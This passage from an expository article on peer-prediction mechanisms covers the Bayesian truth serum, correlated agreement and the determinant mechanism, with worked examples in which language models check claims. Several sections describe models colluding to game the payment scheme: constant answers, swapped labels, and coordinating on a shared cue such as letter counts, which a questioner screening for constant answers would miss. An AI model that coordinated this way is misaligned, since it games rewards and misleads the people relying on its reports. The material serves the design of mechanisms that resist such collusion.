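They illustrate it with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people they asked said "yes", probably because Philadelphia is a large, historic city. The capital is Harrisburg, which only a minority seemed to know. In a simplified model, two thirds of people would vote "yes" if the correct answer is "no", and 20 out of 21 would vote "yes" if it is "yes". Before considering their own knowledge, everyone gives "yes" a 7/12 probability of being correct.

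People who vote "yes" now think it is correct with probability 2/3, so they predict a "yes" share of 2/3 × 20/21 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 6/7. People who vote "no" think "yes" is correct with probability 1/6, so they predict 1/6 × 20/21 + 5/6 × 2/3 = 5/7. The actual "yes" share is 2/3, or 67 percent, and the average prediction is 2/3 × 6/7 + 1/3 × 5/7 = 17/21, or 81 percent. Because fewer people voted "yes" than predicted, "no" is the surprisingly popular answer, and it is correct.

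Weighting each vote by the voter's confidence would not have helped. Prelec and colleagues construct a second question, about whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, where again two thirds of people vote "yes" and are 2/3 sure, and the rest vote "no" and are 5/6 sure. This time the correct answer is "yes", so no method that uses only votes and confidence can get both questions right. The predictions do distinguish the two questions, because they average only 42 percent for Columbia.

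The general proof for two answers starts from the fact that the correct answer gets a larger share of the vote than it would if it were wrong. Each respondent's prediction is a weighted average of those two shares, so nobody predicts more votes for the correct answer than it gets, and anyone who isn't certain predicts fewer.

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 questions, which included state capitals, general knowledge, photographs of skin lesions and the prices of artworks. The rule made 21.3 percent fewer errors than majority voting. On the 290 questions for which they also measured confidence, it made 24.2 percent fewer errors than confidence-weighted voting. The reduction in errors relative to majority voting ranged from 14 percent on general knowledge to 48 percent on state capitals.

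The art questions show where the advantage comes from. Everyone knows that expensive works are rare, and majority voting counts this shared knowledge again with every vote. The average art professional had a 30 percent chance of pricing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but the majority vote did so only 10 percent of the time. The surprisingly popular rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed to judge a work expensive from 50 percent to about 25 percent.

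The rule can't supply knowledge that the respondents lack. If they all predict an even split, it gives the same result as a majority vote. A respondent who wants one answer to win can also enter a dishonestly low prediction for it. To discourage this, Prelec and colleagues suggest paying respondents according to their truth serum scores.

### Experiments with people

The serum depends on people treating their own answer as evidence about others' answers, and they generally do. In the state-capital studies, people who thought a statement was true predicted on average that 73 percent of respondents would call it true, while people who thought it was false predicted 49 percent. Dermatologists who judged a lesion malignant expected 79 percent of their colleagues to call it malignant, while those who judged it benign expected 34 percent to do so.

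Researchers have a harder time measuring whether the serum makes people more honest, because they usually don't know the honest answers. Weaver and Prelec solved this by inventing 24 of the 72 names and terms in their survey, which covered fields such as philosophy and the life sciences. They asked 133 people which items they recognized, and anyone who claimed to recognize an invented one was exaggerating or being careless. Each person also predicted how many others would claim to recognize each item.

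To encourage honesty, the researchers told one group that the third of participants with the highest serum scores would receive $25 each, and that telling the truth would raise their scores. In the control group, they gave $25 each to a random third and asked for honest answers. Some people in each group also earned 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognize. This extra payment led people in the control group to claim more items, both real and fake. People in the serum group, even those earning 10 cents an item, claimed about as many real items as control participants without the extra payment, and fewer fake ones. They also spent longer on the survey (7 minutes 23 seconds, compared with 6 minutes 28 seconds).

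Prelec and two co-authors applied the serum to a more sensitive subject in a survey published in 2012. They e-mailed 5,964 academic psychologists at major American universities and asked whether they had ever engaged in ten questionable research practices; 2,155 responded. The survey was anonymous, so the researchers promised donations to a charity of each respondent's choice. In one group, the size of the donation depended on the respondent's serum score. The researchers told the control group only that they would make a donation.

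| Practice | Control group admitting it | Serum group admitting it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out some of a study's conditions | 27.7% | 27.4% |
| Selectively reporting studies that "worked" | 45.8% | 50.0% |
| Presenting an unexpected finding as predicted | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| Stopping data collection early after getting the desired result | 15.6% | 22.5% |
| Falsifying data | 0.6% | 1.7% |

Averaged over the nine practices other than falsification, admissions rose from 33.0 to 36.6 percent. The proportional increase tended to be larger for practices that respondents found harder to defend, as expected if the serum mainly removes false denials. But after correction for multiple tests, the difference was statistically significant for only two of the ten practices, early stopping and unexpected findings. The link between defensibility and the proportional increase was no longer significant when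 the falsification item was excluded. Interpreting the results also requires assuming that more admissions mean more honesty, which is reasonable when few people would confess to misconduct they had not committed.

Later results are mixed. Schoenegger and Verheyen, in *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, cite a large experiment by Frank and colleagues (2017) as validating the serum on Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay. Their own results were less favourable. Schoenegger had earlier found that the serum changed how people answered philosophical questions on agree–disagree scales, such as whether torture is morally permissible. The two tried to replicate this with a planned sample of 700 people in Britain, divided into four groups. One group received ordinary pay, another the serum, and a third a chance of a bonus as large as the serum's. The fourth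 made the predictions the serum requires, but with no bonus.

Answers under the serum did not differ significantly from answers under ordinary pay. The experiment could have missed a small effect, and Schoenegger and Verheyen don't reject the serum because of this result. They also found weak evidence that making predictions can itself change people's answers. This could confound any experiment in which only the serum group makes predictions, though the control groups in the two studies above made them too.

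A more basic objection is that the participants could not check what the researchers told them. Schoenegger and Verheyen's participants were told that an algorithm developed at MIT and published in *Science* would reward truthful answers, but not how it worked. The psychologists received a link to the *Science* article without an explanation of the scoring. People who believe such a promise may answer more honestly whatever the scoring formula is. The 2012 survey could not separate the effect of asking for the truth from the effect of paying for it. Weaver and Prelec paid the $25 only to the top third of scorers. The serum's theorem concerns expected scores, so it doesn't guarantee that honesty is the best way to finish in the top third.

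Two of Weaver and Prelec's findings partly answer this objection. The serum heavily penalized people who claimed to recognize fake items, although the formula had no information about which items were fake. This supports the scoring, whatever the participants believed. In another experiment, Weaver and Prelec paid people by their serum scores without explaining the payments, and the participants claimed to recognize fewer fake items as the survey went on. The participants seem to have learned from the payments alone, and a language model trained with the serum would likewise have to learn from its scores alone. According to Schoenegger and Verheyen, that experiment had only 27 participants.

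## Why agents can earn as much or more without telling the truth

In a truthful equilibrium, an agent has a reason to be honest only if it expects its peers to be honest. Payments depend on how reports compare with one another, so agents who coordinate on untruthful answers can earn as much as honest agents, and sometimes more.

### Constant answers

Under the logarithmic payments from the claim-checking example, a model whose peer is certain to say "yes" earns −0.278 for "yes" and −0.568 for "no". So if every model always says "yes", none gains by doing anything else. Each earns −0.278, compared with −0.593 for honesty, and avoids the work of checking the claim. Always saying "no" is also an equilibrium, but each model then earns only −0.836.

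Both are uninformative equilibria, in which reports don't depend on what the agents saw. Kong, Ligett and Schoenebeck, in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, find every equilibrium of this mechanism for questions with two answers. They assume a symmetric prior under which seeing an answer makes an agent think its peers are more likely to see it too. There are then between seven and nine equilibria, and in each one all the agents use the same strategy. For a given prior, the equilibria depend only on the break-even probability, which is the chance of a peer saying "yes" at which both reports pay the same. It is 0.666 in the example, which gives seven equilibria:

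| Says "yes" after seeing "yes" | Says "yes" after seeing "no" | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|
| always | always | −0.278 |
| always | 23% of the time | −0.541 |
| always | never (honesty) | −0.593 |
| 56% of the time | always | −0.629 |
| 67% of the time | 67% of the time | −0.657 |
| 88% of the time | never | −0.671 |
| never | never | −0.836 |

The honest equilibrium has the third-highest expected reward. The four equilibria with percentages are fragile because a model randomizes only when both reports give it the same expected reward. If its peers say "yes" slightly more often, "yes" has the higher expected reward and the model stops randomizing.

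Under some of the other rules, agents who all give the same answer can also earn more than honest agents. With the Peer Truth Serum and a published "yes" share of 0.70, models that all say "no" earn 3.33 each, while honest models earn 1.19. This advantage disappears once the published shares reflect the new answers, because matching on an answer that everyone gives earns only 1. In the three-agent version of the Bayesian truth serum, agents who all say "yes" and predict "yes" with certainty receive the maximum score of 2, compared with about 1.54 for honest agents.

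Prelec's original serum does better, because agents who all give and predict the same answer get an information score of 0, while honest models average +0.07. Prelec proved, for an infinite population, that no equilibrium has a higher expected information score than honesty, though others can equal it. If α is 1, however, the agents' total scores sum to zero whatever they do, so as a group they earn no more by being honest.

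### Relabelling

Agents can also report the opposite of what they saw. Kong and Schoenebeck call any consistent renaming of the answers a permutation strategy, and they count honest reporting as one. Renaming loses no information, since a questioner who knew about the renaming could undo it.

Output agreement gives two models the same expected score whether both answer honestly or both invert their answers, because they match with probability 0.66 in either case. In the Bayesian truth serum, models that swap "yes" and "no" in both their answers and their predictions receive the same scores they would have received for reporting honestly.

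Kong and Schoenebeck prove that a truthful mechanism that doesn't know the prior can't pay honest reporting strictly more than every relabelling of the answers, such as swapping "yes" and "no". Suppose 70 percent of the reports are "yes". The models could be honest and see "yes" 70 percent of the time, or they could invert their answers and see "yes" 30 percent of the time. Both cases produce the same reports and therefore the same payments. Feng, Yu and Chen (2022), in *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*, point out that one more bit of information, which answer the models see more often, may be enough to tell the two cases apart.

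The designer calculated the logarithmic payments from the prior, so they already contain this information. If all the models invert, each has an expected payment of only −0.817, and inverting isn't an equilibrium in the example. An inverting peer says "yes" with probability 0.243 if the model saw "yes", and 0.433 if it saw "no". Both probabilities are below the break-even of 0.666, so saying "no" has the higher expected payment in either case. Inverting is an equilibrium only if the break-even lies between those two probabilities.

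### Shared cues

The classification above assumes that each agent knows nothing about the question except its own signal, but real agents often see more. Suppose all the models can see whether the text of a claim has an even number of letters, which is effectively a fair coin flip unrelated to whether the claim is true. They can agree to say "yes" when the number is even and "no" when it is odd.

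Their reports then always match. Mutual information, a standard measure of how much knowing one report reduces uncertainty about another, is zero when the two are independent. It is about 0.018 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) between two honest checks and 0.693 nats between two letter counts, so a rule that rewards correlation pays the letter counters more. They also do better under the logarithmic payments, averaging −0.557 compared with −0.593 for honesty, and none of them gains by deviating.

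In this coordinated equilibrium, the reports vary from claim to claim, so they look informative, and a questioner who screens for constant answers won't notice anything wrong. A majority of deceptive models could coordinate on false answers in the same way.

The letter count is common knowledge among the models, and Waggoner and Chen show in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge* that rewarding agreement can elicit only common knowledge. An earlier version, *Information Elicitation Sans Verification* (Waggoner and Chen, 2013), describes this more favourably, as eliciting the answer that is correct according to what the players commonly know. If everyone knows that long proofs are more often broken, for example, agents can agree to judge proofs by their length. The questioner then gets a sensible guess, but nobody has to read a proof. Agents can do this without planning it together.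 When the question asks for the average of some quantity, Waggoner and Chen find that a natural process of reasoning about the other players leads to the common-knowledge answer, though it may not for other kinds of question.

Paying for agreement can be safe in special cases. In *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) pay agents for ranking pairs of items in the same order as a peer. They assume that the items are interchangeable before anyone inspects them and that each agent's signals are more likely to put two items in their true order than in the reverse. An agent that ranks a pair honestly then expects its peer to be more likely to agree than to disagree. Honest ranking is an equilibrium and pays more than other strategies, provided that agents can't coordinate on an external index of the items, such as a numbered list. If they can, they might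 all rank the items in list order and agree perfectly. A questioner could shuffle the list separately for each agent, but the agents could still coordinate on a cue such as the items' length.

### Making honesty the best-paid equilibrium

Kong, Ligett and Schoenebeck call an equilibrium focal if it pays every agent strictly more than any other equilibrium does. Honesty can't be focal when there are two possible answers and an agent's payment depends on only one peer. *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) attributes this result to earlier work by Jurca and Faltings.

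For honesty to be a strict equilibrium in the example, an agent must earn more for matching its peer's answer than for differing from it, whether the peer says "yes" or "no". The largest payment in the table is therefore always for a match. Honest agents sometimes disagree, so their average includes smaller payments. If all agents always give the answer with the largest matching payment, they earn that payment every time.

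Jurca and Faltings showed in 2009 that payments based on all the other agents' reports can do better if there are at least four agents. The designer can pay most for agreeing with a majority that isn't unanimous, so that agents who all give the same answer earn little. Other payments can remove the unanimous equilibria, but they may leave equilibria in which three agents always give one answer and the fourth always gives the other. The designer finds the payments by solving linear constraints. Jurca and Faltings left open what happens when agents randomize, and whether honesty can be the best-paid equilibrium when agents collude after seeing their signals.

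For two-answer questions, Kong, Ligett and Schoenebeck deal with randomizing agents in two steps. First, they choose payments that make honesty earn more than every other equilibrium except the constant ones. In the example, one such scheme pays 1 when both models answer "no", 0.495 when both answer "yes" and nothing when they differ. Honesty then earns 0.392 and the next best of these equilibria earns 0.382, but always answering "no" still earns 1.

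In the second step, they fine each agent whenever all the *other* agents give the same answer. An agent can't affect its own fine, so the fine doesn't change which strategies are equilibria. Agents who all give the same answer always pay it, while honest agents in a large group rarely do, because some of them usually see something different. With 19 models and a fine of 0.67, always saying "no" earns 0.33 in the example, while honesty still earns about 0.383. In a small group, honest agents may agree by chance and pay the fine too. Honesty can't be focal with only two agents, but for one unfavourable prior, Kong, Ligett and Schoenebeck calculate that at most 30 are needed.

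The designer must know the prior to set these payments, and one answer must be more common than the other, or relabelling the answers would pay as much as honesty. Some rules that compare answers across many questions do not require the prior and still make constant answers unprofitable. Even where honesty pays most, whether agents will settle on it remains an open question.

### What people did when they saw the payments

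Gao, Mao and colleagues tested this with 1,988 online workers, who played 861 games based on a Halloween story. Children visit a house that is equally likely to be one of two types. One type gives out M&M's with probability 0.2 and the other with probability 0.7. Children who don't get M&M's get gummy bears. Each player privately receives a candy and tells a clown which kind it was. The clown can't check the reports and pays the players according to a table shown to them.

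Groups of three or four played 20 or 30 rounds. They couldn't talk to one another, but they saw a summary of the others' claims after each round. Payments ranged from $0.10 to $1.50 a round, and each player received the average as a bonus. The instructions presented false claims as acceptable.

The researchers used a statistical model to infer each player's strategy from the candies and claims.

| Payment rule | Honesty pays | Constant answers pay | Games that ended in constant answers | Games that ended in honesty |
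|---|---|---|---|---|
| One peer, "M&M's" pays more | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | about 46% on "M&M's" | about 5% |
| One peer, both answers pay the same | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% on "gummy bears" | under 4% |
| Three peers, no unanimous equilibrium | $0.90 | $1.50 for three players, $0.90 for the fourth | under 5% | none |
| Three peers, unanimity pays little | $0.50 | $0.15 | under 2% | none |

Under the first rule, only 8 percent of games began with everyone claiming M&M's, so players mostly found this equilibrium as they played. Under the second rule, they favoured gummy bears, which were slightly more common (55 percent of candies). Some wrote afterwards that they had chosen gummy bears for that reason.

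The last two rules stopped players from settling on constant answers but didn't make them honest. Under the third rule, more than half the players used a strategy close to answering at random. Under the fourth, honesty paid much more than unanimity, yet only 16 percent of players were honest throughout.

For comparison, 411 of the workers played alone for a flat $0.90 a round, and two thirds of them were honest in every round. Gao and colleagues conclude that peer prediction may do harm when honesty takes no more effort than strategic behaviour. But the people on flat pay also had no one to coordinate with, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pay. The players in groups also met the same peers every round, which allows strategies that a single round doesn't. Kong, Ligett and Schoenebeck add that nobody told the players that honesty was an equilibrium. Reading a candy's name takes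 no effort, so the experiment also couldn't test how well peer prediction rewards effort, which is one of its main purposes. Flat pay gives people no reason to make an effort, but when a task takes effort, giving the same answer every time also becomes more tempting.

### Checking some of the answers

A questioner may be able to check a few answers with some effort. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) considers students who grade one another's essays while teaching assistants mark a sample. A student can read an essay carefully or glance at its length and grammar.

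They first prove that no mechanism can guarantee that honesty earns the most if it uses only the agents' reports and has no information about how their signals are distributed. Suppose a mechanism can elicit two kinds of signal, and reporting the first earns every agent at least as large a reward as reporting the second. The first could be a cue that takes little effort to observe, and the second the careful judgement that the questioner wants. Agents would then do at least as well by reporting the cue, and strictly better if the judgement takes more effort. The mechanism can't rule this out because it can't distinguish reports of one signal from reports of the other.

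Spot checks add the connection to the truth that peer prediction lacks. The questioner checks each report with probability p and pays according to the result. For unchecked reports, the questioner can either pay a flat amount or use peer prediction. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown show that peer prediction may not require fewer checks than a flat payment, even though it uses more information.

In the claim-checking example, it requires many more. Suppose a spot check reveals whether the claim is true. The questioner pays a model 1 if its report matches the truth about the same claim, and subtracts 1 if its report on one claim matches the truth about another. An honest model matches with probability 0.78 on the same claim and 0.62 on different ones, so its expected payment is 0.16. The expected payment for a model that reports the letter count is 0. If doing the work costs the model 0.01 and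 unchecked reports earn flat pay, honesty earns more than reporting the letter count when 0.16p is greater than 0.01, where p is the share of reports the questioner checks. The questioner therefore needs to check about one report in 16.

Now suppose that the questioner scores unchecked reports in the same way against a peer's reports. Honest models match with probability 0.66 on the same claim and 0.58 on different ones, so they expect 0.08. Letter counters match with probability 1 on the same claim and 0.5 on different ones, so they expect 0.50. Honesty pays more than letter counting only if

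0.16p + 0.08(1 − p) − 0.01 > 0.50(1 − p)

which requires p to be above 0.74. The questioner must check about three reports in four, because the checks have to outweigh what the models earn by coordinating. Making letter counting stop being an equilibrium would take even more checks, about 77 percent, since a model that abandons the cue alone loses its matches with the others.

The general theorem applies when reporting the cue is an equilibrium and pays at least as much as honesty when there are no checks or effort costs. Flat pay then never requires more checks than peer prediction, and it gives a stronger incentive because honesty is the best strategy whatever the other agents do. Gao and colleagues show that, under natural assumptions, the condition holds for every mechanism they knew of that works without the signal distribution.

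The result assumes that agents can coordinate on the cue and that the questioner doesn't care about the total payment. It also treats all agents alike. In 2015, de Alfaro and colleagues proposed another design, which arranges students in layers. Teaching assistants check only the top layer, and each lower layer is scored against the one above. Honesty is the only equilibrium if the top layer has enough incentive to be honest and students know which layer they are in.

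Effort is hard to reward even without a cue. Shnayder and Parkes (2016), in *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, simulated several mechanisms on three million peer assessments from online courses. Peers disagreed so often that the gain from effort was fairly small under every mechanism.

### Agents that learn from their payments

Agents can also reach an equilibrium by trial and error, without reasoning about what others will do, and which one they reach depends on where they start. *Measuring Performance of Peer Prediction Mechanisms Using Replicator Dynamics* (Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes, 2016) models a population in which strategies that earn more than average become more common. It measures a mechanism's robustness by its basin of attraction for honesty, the set of starting points from which the population ends up honest. In models fitted to peer evaluations from online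 courses, newer mechanisms were significantly more robust than older ones.

The basin is easy to calculate for the logarithmic payments if the models follow a simpler learning rule. They all start with the same two probabilities of saying "yes", one for each signal, and gradually shift towards whichever report currently pays better. If all pairs of starting probabilities are equally likely, 8 percent lead to honesty, 20 percent to always saying "yes", and 72 percent to always saying "no", the worst-paid of the seven equilibria. Learning agents therefore don't necessarily find the equilibrium that pays best.

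Starting points lead to honesty only when reports already follow the checks closely. If models that see "yes" always say so, models that see "no" must start out saying so more than 77 percent of the time. The threshold is 88 percent for models that see "yes" when models that see "no" always say so. These limits come from two of the randomized equilibria in the table, which lie on the border of the basin.

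Feng and colleagues prove a much more favourable result for a different payment rule. Two agents answer a series of questions, each with two possible answers. In each round, an agent earns 1 if its report matches its peer's current report, and loses 1 if it matches the peer's previous report. Each agent has four strategies: tell the truth, report the opposite of its signal, always say "yes" or always say "no". It keeps a running total of what each strategy would have earned, and is more likely to choose strategies with higher totals.

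The totals for constant answers stay between −1 and 1. An agent that always says "yes" gains 1 when its peer says "yes" and loses 1 in the next round, so the payments cancel. The totals for honesty and inversion always add up to zero, so at least one of them is always zero or higher, and the agent keeps trying it. If one agent is mostly honest while the other mostly inverts, both lose reward and eventually change. Once both use the same strategy, their rewards reinforce it. With probability 1, the agents end up either both honest or both inverting, whatever happened in the early rounds.

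Their early experience does affect which of the two they reach. If honesty builds a large enough lead for both agents, they are very likely to stay honest, but the same is true of inversion. The learning rule matters as well. A common standard for learning algorithms is "no regret", meaning that, on average, an agent couldn't have done much better by sticking to a single option. Feng and colleagues show that this standard doesn't guarantee honesty, since two agents can satisfy it while following a prearranged sequence of answers that ignores their signals.

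The theorem requires each kind of agreement between signals to be more likely than each kind of disagreement. The claim-checking example doesn't meet this condition, because both models get "no" with probability 0.13, while the first gets "yes" and the second "no" with probability 0.17. It would meet the condition if only half the claims were true. The paper's simulations also use signals that violate it, so they don't test the theorem. A later revision added another technical condition after a reader found a gap in the proof.

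The four options don't include reporting a shared cue, such as whether a claim has an even number of letters. If both agents reported that cue, each would earn an average of 0.50 a round, compared with 0.08 for honesty in the example.

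## Scoring agents across many questions by mutual information

With only one answer from each agent, a questioner can't tell whether two agents agree because they saw the same thing or because they always say the same thing. Answers to several questions can separate the two cases. If the agents looked at the questions, their answers match more often on the same question than across different questions, whereas agents who always say "yes" match equally often in both comparisons. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, used this difference to set payments for crowd workers, who may not bother to look at the questions.

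Their rule applies to questions with two possible answers. In its simplest form it has two steps:

1. The questioner picks a question that both agents answered (the bonus question) and pays 1 if their answers match.
2. The questioner picks a second question that the agent answered and a third that the peer answered (the penalty questions), and subtracts 1 if those two answers match.

The agents don't know which questions will play which role. In the claim-checking example, each honest model's expected score is 0.66 − 0.58 = 0.08, as calculated earlier. A model that always says "yes" or guesses at random has an expected score of 0 whatever its peer does. Constant answers are still an equilibrium, because no strategy has an expected score above 0 against a peer whose answers contain no information, but they no longer score higher than honest answers.

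The rule also needs a smaller gap between the best and worst payments to reward effort. A check is worth making once the questioner scales the payments by more than 12.5 times the cost of the check, and at that threshold the gap is 25 times the cost. With the logarithmic payments of Miller and colleagues, the gap was about 44 times the cost.

Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that full effort followed by honest reporting is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium gives any agent a higher reward. They assume that each question has a correct answer, which an agent who tries will find at least half the time. If all agents invert their answers, they get the same reward as if they were all honest. But if each question has even a small chance of going to a "trusted" agent, who is honest and more accurate than a coin toss, then honesty is essentially the only equilibrium. This holds even if the questioner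 doesn't know which agents are trusted.

### More than two answers

With three or more answers, paying only for exact matches can fail. In the earlier proof-checking example, models see a severe error, a minor error or no error. For each pair of answers, let

Δ(i, j) = Pr(first sees i and second sees j) − Pr(first sees i) × Pr(second sees j)

A positive entry means that the pair turns up more often on the same proof than on different proofs.

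| | Peer sees "severe" | Peer sees "minor" | Peer sees "none" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model sees "severe" | +0.0576 | +0.0144 | −0.0720 |
| Model sees "minor" | +0.0144 | +0.0036 | −0.0180 |
| Model sees "none" | −0.0720 | −0.0180 | +0.0900 |

If only exact matches count, the expected score for honest models is the sum of the diagonal, 0.151. But a model that sees a minor error does better to call it severe, because 0.0144 is larger than 0.0036. This raises its expected score to 0.162, so honesty is not an equilibrium. If its peer does the same, the expected score rises to 0.180.

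Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, prove that exact matching works if the answers are "categorical", meaning that one agent's answer makes every other answer less likely from its peer. They tested for this property in 325,523 peer assessments by students in 17 online courses. It held for about a third of the grading questions with three options, and for none with more. Grades have an order, so a grader who gives an essay 2 out of 5 should think the next grader more likely than before to give it 3.

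Their solution, the correlated agreement mechanism, keeps the bonus and penalty questions but counts two answers as agreeing whenever their entry in the table is positive. "Severe" and "minor" now count as agreeing. The expected score for honest models is the sum of all the positive entries, 0.180. No strategies can score higher, since the expected score for any pair of strategies is the sum of some selection of the entries, and the best selection has every positive entry and no negative one.

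Shnayder and colleagues call this guarantee informed truthfulness. Two honest agents have an expected score at least as high as any other pair of strategies, and strictly higher than any pair in which one agent's reports don't depend on what it saw. The definition allows ties between informative strategies. Here, a model that calls minor errors severe scores 0.180, the same as an honest model, so the questioner can rely on learning whether the model found an error but not how bad the error was. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) shows that, with an honest peer, such ties can't occur if no two rows and no two columns of the table have the same pattern of signs. In this table, the rows for "severe" and "minor" have the same pattern.

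The designer must know the signs of the entries, but not their sizes. With many questions, she can estimate the signs from the reports, but then the guarantee is only approximate. Schoenebeck and Yu (2020), in *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, learn the scoring function itself from the reports, also with an approximate guarantee. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) applies the bonus-and-penalty scheme to federated learning, in which several clients train a shared model without pooling their data.

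### Paying for information

These payments are all positive when two agents' reports are informative about each other and zero when they aren't. Kong and Schoenebeck made this the general principle: pay each agent the mutual information between its reports and a peer's. Write U(x, y) for the probability that the agent reports x and the peer reports y on the same question, and V(x, y) for the product of the two separate probabilities. For any convex function f with f(1) = 0, they define the f-mutual information as

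MI(X; Y) = Σ U(x, y) × f( V(x, y) / U(x, y) )

with the sum running over all pairs of answers. If the reports are independent, U equals V and the sum is zero. Setting f(t) = −ln t gives Shannon's mutual information, the measure used earlier (0.018 nats for two honest claim-checkers). Setting f(t) = |t − 1| gives the total variation version, Σ |U − V|. This is 0.16 in the example, exactly twice what honest models expect under the rule of Dasgupta and Ghosh.

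All these measures satisfy the data processing inequality. If X′ is a report that an agent produces from its signal X, without any other information about Y, then

MI(X′; Y) ≤ MI(X; Y)

To prove it, suppose the agent reports r with probability θ(r|x) after seeing x. Split each signal x into separate cases, one for each report that might follow. This multiplies U and V by the same factor, θ(r|x), so their ratio stays the same and so does the sum. Then merge all the cases that lead to the same report. Because f is convex, merging two cells can't raise the total:

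(U₁ + U₂) f( (V₁ + V₂) / (U₁ + U₂) ) ≤ U₁ f(V₁/U₁) + U₂ f(V₂/U₂)

Every strategy is a split followed by a merger, so the inequality holds for all strategies. For instance, if a claim-checker says "yes" half the time when it sees "no", the Shannon mutual information between its reports and an honest peer's falls from 0.018 to 0.007 nats.

Whatever the peer does, the mutual information between the two reports is at most that between the agent's signal and the peer's report, and honest reporting achieves this maximum. Honesty is therefore a best reply to every peer strategy, and Kong and Schoenebeck call a mechanism with this property dominantly truthful. Applying the inequality to the peer as well shows that no pair of strategies earns more than mutual honesty, although relabelling still earns the same.

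Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule has a weaker guarantee because it matches mutual information only when the two agents' reports are positively correlated. If the peer inverts its answers, an honest model has an expected score of −0.08 and would score higher by inverting its own.

The older single-question rules also fit the framework. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that using one variable to forecast another raises the expected logarithmic score by exactly the Shannon mutual information between them. Under the payments of Miller and colleagues, honest models average −0.593, while a forecast based only on the prior would average −0.611. The difference of 0.018 nats is the mutual information. But that mechanism calculates its forecasts from the prior, not from the reports it receives. If all the models report "yes", each appears to gain almost 0.08 over the prior forecast, although their reports contain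 no information.

In Prelec's serum, the information score for an answer k is ln Pr(k|w) − ln Pr(k|j). This is the logarithmic score of a forecast of k made from the actual state w, minus the score of one made from a peer's signal j. When agents answer honestly, the average score is therefore the information that the answer and the state share beyond what the peer's signal provides. Honest models in the example received an average of 0.07.

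The framework's weakness is that the questioner needs the whole distribution of reports but has only a sample. Kong and Schoenebeck admit to some "wishful thinking" here, and their general mechanism needs infinitely many questions. With few questions, unrelated answers can look related by chance. Suppose the questioner estimates Shannon information from just two questions, treating the observed frequencies as the true probabilities. The estimate is 0.693 if both agents change their answer between the questions, and 0 otherwise. Honest claim-checkers both change with probability 0.196, so their expected score is 0.136. Two models that toss coins both change with probability 0.25, so their expected score is higher, at 0.173.

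### The determinant mechanism

Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, found a measure that a questioner can estimate without this bias from a handful of questions. It is the determinant of the table of joint probabilities. With two answers, that means multiplying the two "agree" probabilities and subtracting the product of the two "disagree" probabilities:

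0.53 × 0.13 − 0.17 × 0.17 = 0.04

The determinant is zero if the reports are independent. For questions with C possible answers, the mechanism has four steps:

1. Both agents answer at least 2C similar questions, in separately shuffled orders and without communicating.
2. The questioner splits the questions into two batches of at least C each.
3. For each batch, the questioner makes a C × C table that counts how often each pair of answers occurred, and calculates its determinant.
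4. The questioner multiplies the two determinants and pays the agent the result, summed over its peers.

With four yes-or-no questions, each batch has two. A batch's determinant is 1 if both models answer "yes" to one question and "no" to the other. It is −1 if the models disagree on both questions and each answers "yes" once, and 0 otherwise. The average for honest claim-checkers is 2 × 0.53 × 0.13 − 2 × 0.17 × 0.17 = 0.08. The batches are independent, so the expected payment is 0.08², or 0.0064.

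The estimate is unbiased because each question falls into only one cell of the table. Multiplying the number of questions on which both agents say "yes" by the number on which both say "no" therefore counts ordered pairs of different questions, where both say "yes" to the first and "no" to the second. A batch of n questions has n(n − 1) ordered pairs, and each is of this kind with probability 0.53 × 0.13. The same argument applies to the disagreements, so the average determinant is exactly n(n − 1) × 0.04 for any n of at least 2. With C answers, each term of the determinant involves C different questions, so C questions per batch are enough.

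The questioner uses a second batch because the determinant can be negative. If one model inverts its answers, for example, it becomes −0.04. The questioner multiplies the determinants of the two separate batches, so a model that inverts alone changes the sign in both and earns the same as before. If everyone inverts, the two "agree" probabilities change places and the determinant is still 0.04. Squaring a single batch's determinant would also remove the minus sign, but coin-tossing models would then average 0.25, more than the 0.196 for honest ones. With two batches, coin tossing averages 0.

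A strategy is a table of probabilities, with a row for each signal and a column for each report. The determinant for the reports equals the determinant for the signals times the determinants of the two agents' strategy tables. Each strategy determinant lies between −1 and 1, and equals −1 or 1 only for honesty or another relabelling, so honesty is a best reply. The model that says "yes" half the time after seeing "no" has a strategy determinant of 0.5, which cuts its payment to a quarter. The questioner needs no prior, and the agents don't need to share one.

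In this smallest case, the expected payment is the square of what Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule pays. With squaring, the questioner doesn't have to know whether the agents' answers are positively or negatively correlated, but the payment is small compared with its noise. With four questions, honest claim-checkers earn 1 with probability 0.022, lose 1 with probability 0.016, and otherwise get nothing. To make the four checks worthwhile, the questioner would have to multiply the payments by more than 625 times the cost of one check. Using more questions per batch reduces the noise.

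The scores can also rank agents by accuracy. Kong assumes that the agents err independently given the correct answer, and that at least three of them are informative. The determinant for two agents' reports is then the product of each agent's determinant with the truth, divided by a number that depends only on how common each correct answer is. In the example, the determinant is 0.08 × 0.08 / 0.16 = 0.04. So a questioner can find out which models check claims more accurately without ever learning which claims are true. Peer Elicitation Games uses the determinant score to reward language models that judge another model's answers.

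### What the proofs assume

All these results assume that the questions are independent and look alike until an agent examines them, and that agents don't communicate. The determinant mechanism also assumes that each agent uses the same strategy on every question. The table gives the expected payments in the claim-checking example when two models break these assumptions. The payments for the determinant mechanism are based on four questions.

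| What happens | Agreement rule (Dasgupta and Ghosh) | Determinant rule |
|---|---|---|
| Both check honestly | 0.08 | 0.0064 |
| Both check honestly, but the claims are all true or all false together | 0 | 0 |
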